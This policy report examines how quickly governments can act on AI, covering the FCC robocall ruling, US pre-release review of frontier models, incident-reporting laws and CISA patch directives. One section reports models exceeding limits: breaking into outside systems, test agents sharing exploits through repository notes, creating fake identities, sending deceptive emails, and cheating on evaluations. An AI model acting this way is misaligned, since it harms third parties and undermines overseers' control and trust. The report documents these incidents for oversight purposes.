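# AI Governance Mechanisms That Act Within Weeks

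## How to time a government response to AI

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as they regulate everything else, through statutes and the detailed rules that agencies write under them, which usually take years. A smaller group of instruments works in days or weeks. For example, a cyber-security agency can warn the public about a software flaw, a regulator can order a company to suspend a service, or an export office can tell a manufacturer that it now needs a licence. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw two models already in use. These faster instruments matter more for AI than for most technologies because the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, can improve a great deal between releases.

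The measured speed of these instruments depends on when one starts and stops counting.

### Why ordinary rule-making takes years

In the United States, Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies, which make rules through a process called notice and comment, set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and anyone may send written comments. The agency must consider them, and courts expect it to answer every significant one. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

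An agency could finish a rule in a few months if it took only the minimum time the law requires, but agencies rarely do. Much of the time goes to collecting evidence, estimating costs, clearing the draft with the White House and building a record that can withstand a likely lawsuit. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules for a 2009 report and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

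The European Union's AI Act took about as long, by a different route. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The member states agreed their position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and negotiators struck a deal that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost nothing in it applied yet. Article 113 set later dates for the rest: 2 February 2025 for bans on a few practices, 2 August 2025 for duties on providers of general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 for most other provisions, and 2 August 2027 for rules on AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The first bans applied 1,383 days after the Commission proposed the Act.

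The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to work out those rules partway through the legislative process. But a slower process also gives people time to catch mistakes through comments and negotiation before the rules bind anyone, and mistakes in a hurried measure can be harmful.

### Four clocks

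Four intervals describe how quickly a government acted:

- Decision time runs from the triggering event to the day an authority decides on a measure.
- Legal lag runs from that decision to the day the measure has legal force.
- Compliance time runs from legal force to the day the people bound by the measure actually do what it requires.
- Correction time runs from legal force to the day an authority or court lifts, narrows or replaces the measure.

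Response time, the figure people usually quote, is decision time plus legal lag. It doesn't measure whether anyone complied, and it depends on a judgement about what the trigger was, which can change the figure by months.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Saturday 20 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent a script to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician made a recording in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice the same day, for $150. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls with the recording by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday. The message urged New Hampshire Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and skip Tuesday's presidential primary. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democrat running a campaign to write in Biden's name.

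The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, responded with a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024). A declaratory ruling states what an existing law means, in this case the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling held that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. According to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, the FCC's chair had proposed this on 31 January. The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect. Decision time, counted from the calls, was 12 days and legal lag was six, so response time was 18 days.

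The ruling did less than the publicity suggested. The FCC announced in a press release (2024) that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but such calls remained legal for callers who had consent and met the other restrictions, as the law firm Wiley pointed out the next day in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

The FCC was also able to respond in 18 days largely because of work it had done before anyone cloned Biden's voice. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing prohibition. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general wrote in to agree. No commenter opposed the reading. Counted from the start of the inquiry, the response took 84 days.

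The FCC's ruling came too late for the voters who got the calls. The primary was on day 2, and the FCC acted 16 days later. In emergency response this is called a miss, meaning that the danger was real but no measure took effect in time. Voters did get corrections before the polls opened. The White House said on Monday that the call was fake, and the Democrat whose number Kramer had used spent the time until the vote correcting the message with as many people as possible.

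Measures against named parties took very different amounts of time. The FCC received the results of an industry group's tracing of the calls on 31 January. On 6 February, day 16, it ordered Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put a number of the calls on the network, to stop carrying unlawful robocalls. It also told all other US carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours.

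Fines took far longer. An agency can interpret a statute without knowing who broke it, but it has to identify the violator before it can impose a fine. Kramer's role became public only when the magician spoke to reporters on 23 February. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine on 23 May, gave Kramer a chance to contest it, received no substantive response, and adopted the fine on 26 September. It calculated the amount by multiplying a base of $1,000 by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubling the result because of the gravity of the conduct. Lingo settled for $1 million on 21 August.

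Neither penalty was based on the February ruling. The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for the falsified number, and Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted that the agency had not accused Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA.

The courts were slower still. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced criminal charges against Kramer on 23 May 2024 (a day later, according to the FCC's order), and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025). Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had sued on 14 March 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction, the courts' quick remedy for such cases, but the judge refused. On 21 November 2025, after Kramer failed to appear, the court awarded each voter $7,500 and issued a nationwide injunction against him.

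That judgment did apply the TCPA. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) quoted the statute's ban on "an artificial or prerecorded voice" and attributed $500 of each voter's damages, before tripling, to violations of that ban. Since the calls played a recording, the word "prerecorded" would have covered them even if the FCC had never ruled on AI voices. The ruling probably mattered more for AI callers that generate speech live.

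| Measure | Decision (day) | Legal effect (day) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Lingo to stop unlawful calls | 16 | 16 | 48 hours allowed |
| Ruling that AI voices need consent | 12 | 18 | No public trace |
| Settlement with Lingo | 213 | 213 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
| FCC fine on Kramer | 249 | 253 | Kramer refused to pay |
| Judgment for the three voters | 670 | 670 | Kramer refused to pay |

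Day 0 is 21 January 2024. The compliance column is the weakest part of the record because callers comply with the ruling by getting consent or not calling, and neither is recorded. Kramer's position is at least clear. He had 30 days to pay the FCC before the Justice Department could collect, according to CyberScoop, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December 2025 that he would not pay the fine or the voters. It is fair to say that the US government responded to the Biden robocall in 18 days, but that the man responsible had paid nothing after 22 months.

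### What happened to the fast ruling afterwards

The FCC also tried ordinary rulemaking in the same docket. It adopted a proposed rule on AI-generated calls on 7 August 2024 and published it in the *Federal Register* on 10 September (FCC, 2024). It allowed 30 days from publication for comments and 45 for replies, but consumer groups were still replying on 15 November, the date of the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and the agency has since leaned towards loosening its rules. The FCC took 18 days to interpret an existing duty on AI-generated calls, but in more than two years it has apparently not issued a final rule creating a new one.

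Courts may disagree with an agency's interpretation of a statute. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *TCPA in Turmoil* explains that federal trial courts must now interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) themselves, giving the FCC's view respect but no more. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) listed the FCC's AI-voice ruling among those open to fresh challenge, since a clone of a real person's voice is arguably not "artificial".

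Interpretive rules are faster to issue than rules that go through notice and comment, but they never bind courts, while notice-and-comment rules carry the force of law, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power*. Even so, notice and comment may not protect a rule much better. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) describes a case in which a full FCC regulation required written consent for prerecorded telemarketing calls. A federal appeals court refused to apply it because the statute has no such requirement.

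The ruling was still in place in October 2026, so its correction time was already at least two years and eight months. That month, Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the FCC was considering a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on mobile phones without consent. A decision was possible by late October, days before the midterm elections. A waiver would narrow the ruling and so end the correction time, but it would not show that the ruling had been a mistake, because authorities also undo measures when the people in charge change.

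### Four possible reasons for speed

Four features could plausibly explain why a measure takes effect within weeks. Existing law may already authorize it, so no new legislation is needed. It may apply to a single party, so the authority doesn't have to work out how a rule would affect a whole industry. The law may require no prior consultation. Compliance may also be a simple act, such as switching something off, that needs no long transition.

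The robocall case is mixed evidence for each of these ideas. The ruling used a 1991 statute, which supports the view that existing power matters most. But it bound every caller in the country, so a fast response does not have to address a single party. The FCC could have issued the ruling without consultation, though it had consulted earlier. Kramer's fine took 249 days even though the FCC already had the power, the target was one man, no public consultation was necessary, and complying only meant paying money. It took that long because investigators had to find him and the law gave him a right to answer.

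Existing power is probably the best supported of the four. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms, such as legal mandates, emergency procedures and international forums, and rarely create new ones. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries could act at once because they already existed. In 2020 the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers to activate, and countries improvised separately. Authority also has to be accepted, since responses stall when people dispute who is entitled to decide.

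Drafting in advance helps for the same reason. Chatham House cites a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. The US had fully drafted the amendment years before governments were ready to agree to it. The FCC's November 2023 inquiry served a similar purpose on a small scale.

Three crises are limited evidence, and none of them involved AI. The paper is also about durable international cooperation rather than response time, and the two can differ. The WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it produced very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. Yet by that evening, an independent security researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

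## Find out what a model can do and what has gone wrong

The researcher who stopped WannaCry in an evening could study the malicious code because copies of it were on infected machines, but most frontier models run only on their developers' own servers. To learn what such a model can do, officials have to get access from the developer before release or wait for someone to report that the model has caused trouble. The United States set up an early-access scheme in the summer of 2026. California and the European Union require certain incident reports, and New York will do so from January 2027.

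### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking, in April, the White House decided it wanted a more formal arrangement.

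President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An unsigned draft had asked developers to give the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order cut that to 30, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce two things:

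- A classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, the civilian cyber-security agency.
- A voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

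The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so a developer that uses the whole process waits longer than a month to release its model to the public. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models.

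The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their deadline with a framework dated 31 July, 59 days after the order, but they didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials briefed a wider group of companies at the White House on 4 August.

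The public's information comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are excluded. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together.

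Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It then agreed with the government to narrow the request. The government answered on 30 October. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and withheld every page. It withheld the framework under the exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents.

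Secrecy is partly justified, because a published cyber threshold would tell attackers which models are worth stealing. But it also prevents smaller developers from knowing whether the government would want to see their next model, and outsiders from checking whether reviewers treated two companies alike. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put frontier oversight under civilian leadership, argued that AI governance should take place where people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

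CAISI would be the obvious body to provide that openness, but its position has become less certain. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations days after the order. It still published one on a Chinese model in July. The Commerce Department has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its job as leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which leaves the classified benchmarks to the NSA. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

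### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The first real use of early access came before the framework existed. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol, and had been showing officials what the models could do. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to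 restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June by opening GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to a source, the company had a "green light" by 7 July, and it released the models to everyone on 9 July. The restriction lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff to expect.

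This case is odd by the standard of the previous section's four possible reasons for speed, because no agency invoked a legal power to make OpenAI wait. But only one company had to comply, and it could do so simply by delaying a release. It also helped that officials already knew the model, since OpenAI had been working with them on the release before the action against Anthropic.

It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. Altman said reviewers flagged concerns and OpenAI resolved them, but the account in Quartz (2026) doesn't list the concerns. If CAISI found a serious weakness, fixing it was worth a 13-day delay. If it found little, the government kept a useful tool from defenders and paying customers over a false alarm. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI had already warned that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools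 from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing system has a standard, an official who decides whether a product meets it, and a consequence for going ahead without approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the US now has all three. The think tank, which is aligned with the Democrats, accepts that no single step created a licence and bases its argument on the sequence of events. Ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, another leading developer held back a launch because officials asked it to. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as a threat to every later developer.

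The complaint crosses party lines. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that anyone had cleared GPT-5.6, said that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to the order's no-licensing clause. By the official's account, companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, and all testing is voluntary.

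The clause is weaker than that answer implies. It only prevents officials from reading that one section of the order as authority for a licence. It doesn't limit the Commerce Department's power under export-control law, which the department used against Anthropic. Lutnick's own description of the process doesn't support the White House either. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* records that, when the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

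Still, the evidence that OpenAI was coerced is circumstantial. It had its own reasons to cooperate, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Differing descriptions of the partner list show how hard it is to tell cooperation from coercion. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it.

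"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and July, when a company with a very capable model could reasonably expect trouble if it ignored a request. Whether the description still fits depends on how officials use a document that outsiders can't read. Unlike a licensing statute, the arrangement gives developers no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials to answer and no obvious way to appeal, and these differences are important when judging its speed.

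### How long a credible test takes

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has the clearest dates. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published a summary on 17 July, 31 days after the release. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall abilities and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber abilities. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits.

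Twenty-two days would fit inside the order's 30-day window but would leave little time to fix anything. In this case the result could not have stopped the release, because anyone could download the model on the first day. CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

The review of GPT-5.6 was faster. The go-ahead came 11 days after the limited preview began, but officials had seen the model's abilities before that, so the review took at least 11 days. OpenAI had spent several weeks trying to break the safeguards itself, including more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks. A government team working for a week or two depends heavily on such testing, and the developer can choose how to present the results.

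Showing that a model is dangerous can take much less time than showing that it is safe, because one successful demonstration is enough. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government acted on 12 June, reportedly after Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. To show that a model is safe, testers have to try many prompts and tools, because finding no problem may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. Models can also distort the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety. Thirty days is probably enough to find some serious problems, but not enough to be confident that there are none.

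Developers can also withdraw access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. Some cooperation has continued. UK AISI reported on 1 December that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

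### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Testing before release can't find every problem, so legislators have also required developers to report what goes wrong. Four sets of rules matter most for frontier models.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since 1 January 2026 |
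| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for fuller details | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |

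California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a death or serious injury is imminent, they must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept its own shorter reporting deadline.

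The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU Code sets specific deadlines. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber-security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta declined, so it is bound only by the Act's requirement. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching that requirement since 2 August 2026.

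The Cyber Resilience Act is a product-safety law and doesn't mention frontier models. It requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A coding assistant that people install would normally count as a product, but a model that people use only through a website usually would not.

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the event or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore take months to notice an incident and still report on time. The rules also set no deadlines for the authority. California's emergency office can review a report and pass it on, but the law gives it no power to make the developer stop anything.

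### What has come to light so far

Almost nothing is public about what developers have reported under these laws. California exempts the reports from its public-records act, and the emergency office's first annual summary, with names removed, is not due until 2027.

The companies themselves disclosed the incidents that people know about. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported that one of their models had breached another organization's systems during testing. Nolan reports that in Meta's case, a contractor's mistake in setting up a cyber-security test left the model Muse Spark 1.1 with internet access. The model found a flaw in an outside service, broke in and made unauthorized changes.

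OpenAI's case lasted longer. Its researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, back to early May. Agents testing an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became something like a message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and handed over tasks. The researchers presented a detailed account at a security conference in the first week of August, about three months after the first notes.

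Government testers have had incidents too. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own cyber tests in July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. None of the four sets of rules would require a government evaluator to report such incidents.

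### What "serious incident" leaves out

California uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

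The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore have nothing to report under this heading until somebody was hurt. The EU Code does better because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

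Meta's breach would probably not count in California, because nobody was injured and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The OpenAI agents come closer to qualifying, as a case of deception, but it is arguable whether notes in a shared repository were meant to deceive anyone. Near misses, where a model tries something dangerous and fails, also mostly fall outside the definitions.

The most important omission from the four sets of rules is the discovery that a safeguard doesn't work. The jailbreak that reportedly led the US government to act against Fable 5 had not led to any injury or theft, so it would probably not have been reportable under any of them. Officials learned of it within three days of the model's release, reportedly because another company had found it. A researcher with fewer connections might not have known whom to call, or might not have been believed.

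CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, has proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, try it on other developers' models, judge its severity, share the result within the government and decide what to make public. Testing an attack on several models would help settle disputes like the one over Fable 5, where Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other public models.

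### Models used only inside a company

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. The federal framework barely covers this period. It schedules its review backward from a planned release, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The review therefore never starts for a model that a company keeps for its own research. The framework's limit on employees' access would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but only after the developer has chosen to submit the model.

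California comes closest to covering unreleased models. Its definition of an incident includes them, and large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These assessments are also confidential. The EU's duties, by contrast, generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026).

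Unreleased models pose a real danger, since one was partly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A three-month reporting cycle is also slow compared with how quickly models can be released. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to general release in under two weeks.

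## Warn those exposed through security advisories and patch deadlines

Officials' quickest response to a known danger is to warn the people exposed to it. A warning needs no new law and no cooperation from an AI developer, and an agency can publish one within hours. Cyber-security agencies have warned about software flaws for decades, and they now use the same system for flaws that AI finds. In the United States, the system ends with an order to patch by a deadline, which binds only part of the federal government.

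### From a reported flaw to a binding order

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the software and keeps quiet until they have a fix. The flaw also gets a number in a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. At this stage, only manufacturers with a reporting duty, such as the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, have to do anything.

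A national cyber-security agency then decides how strongly to warn people. CISA's guide to this decision has four outcomes, ranging from "track" (fix the flaw in the normal update cycle) to "act" (leaders should step in and fix it as soon as possible). If the flaw is serious, the agency publishes an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and recommends voluntary actions. People often call these CERT advisories, after the computer emergency response teams that many countries set up to write them.

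Some organisations must follow the advice once CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the catalogue in November 2021. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and a clear remedy such as a patch.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive (BOD), a compulsory instruction to federal agencies. The law it cites lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue these directives to civilian executive-branch agencies. They don't cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The deadlines don't bind hospitals, banks, state governments or AI developers. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive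 branch," said Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, in remarks reported by AFCEA, a military communications association.

CISA can act quickly partly because it only instructs other parts of the US government. But it has had little power to punish agencies that are late. The 2021 order required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

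### Directive 26-04

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, eight days after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier AI. The directive replaced a 2019 order on internet-facing systems and the 2021 order, under which agencies usually had two or three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, however dangerous it was.

AI was one of the main reasons for the change. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Defenders were also getting slower. A Verizon study cited by CISA officials found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix had risen to 43 days.

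The new directive sets the deadline by four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, as opposed to partial control?

Agencies answer the first question themselves, and CISA publishes answers to the other three. The four answers make 16 combinations, which lead to five deadlines. The security vendor Tenable lists them in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

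| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Flaw isn't listed yet, but the system is exposed, the attack is automatable and it gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws, and several risky unlisted ones |
| 60 days | System isn't exposed, and the attack is automatable but gives only partial control |
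| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The patch deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first, according to the vendor Automox. An agency may get more time if it disconnects the system from the internet.

The check for intruders is new. A patch closes the hole but doesn't remove an attacker who has already come through it. Under CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, an agency works out within two hours of a listing whether the flaw needs a check. Within a day it saves evidence, starting with data in memory that would be lost if the computer were switched off, and then installs the patch. Within 72 hours it finishes a report on what it found.

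Agencies had to revise their policies immediately. They had 60 days, until 9 August, to update their processes for ordinary flaws, and 180 days, until 7 December, to meet all the deadlines in the table.

It is unclear whether agencies can do this. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, which suggests that the directive could save work overall. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA has also published ratings for only 45.8% of CVE-listed flaws, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, so agencies must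 assess the rest themselves. Garrity's company sells such ratings, so it benefits from pointing this out.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that worried them, but the maintainers left the bugs alone because nobody could see a way to exploit them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks earlier this year and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a web server without a password.

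The PHP maintainers released fixed versions on 21 October. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that CISA published an advisory the same day, urging organizations to patch immediately although it hadn't yet seen any attacks. On the evening of Monday 26 October, CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch them. The advisory came less than a day after the public disclosure, the order came after five days, and the deadline fell after eight.

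Moses, Amazon's security chief, reported that the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. The order came nine days after that attempt.

CISA had some reason to wait, because the early evidence was poor. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then retracted their claims. When CISA listed the flaws, it wouldn't describe what it had seen and pointed to its rule that failed attempts count as exploitation. The rule lets CISA act before it can prove that an attack has worked, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

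The attacks eventually worked. On 27 October, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that researchers at the AI company Perplexity had caught an attacker running code on one of their decoys, in what appeared to be the first confirmed success. A day later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network with links to the US government.

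The warning disrupted services because CISA advised anyone who couldn't patch at once to take their PHP systems offline. Dozens of governments and businesses took websites down that week. Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded.

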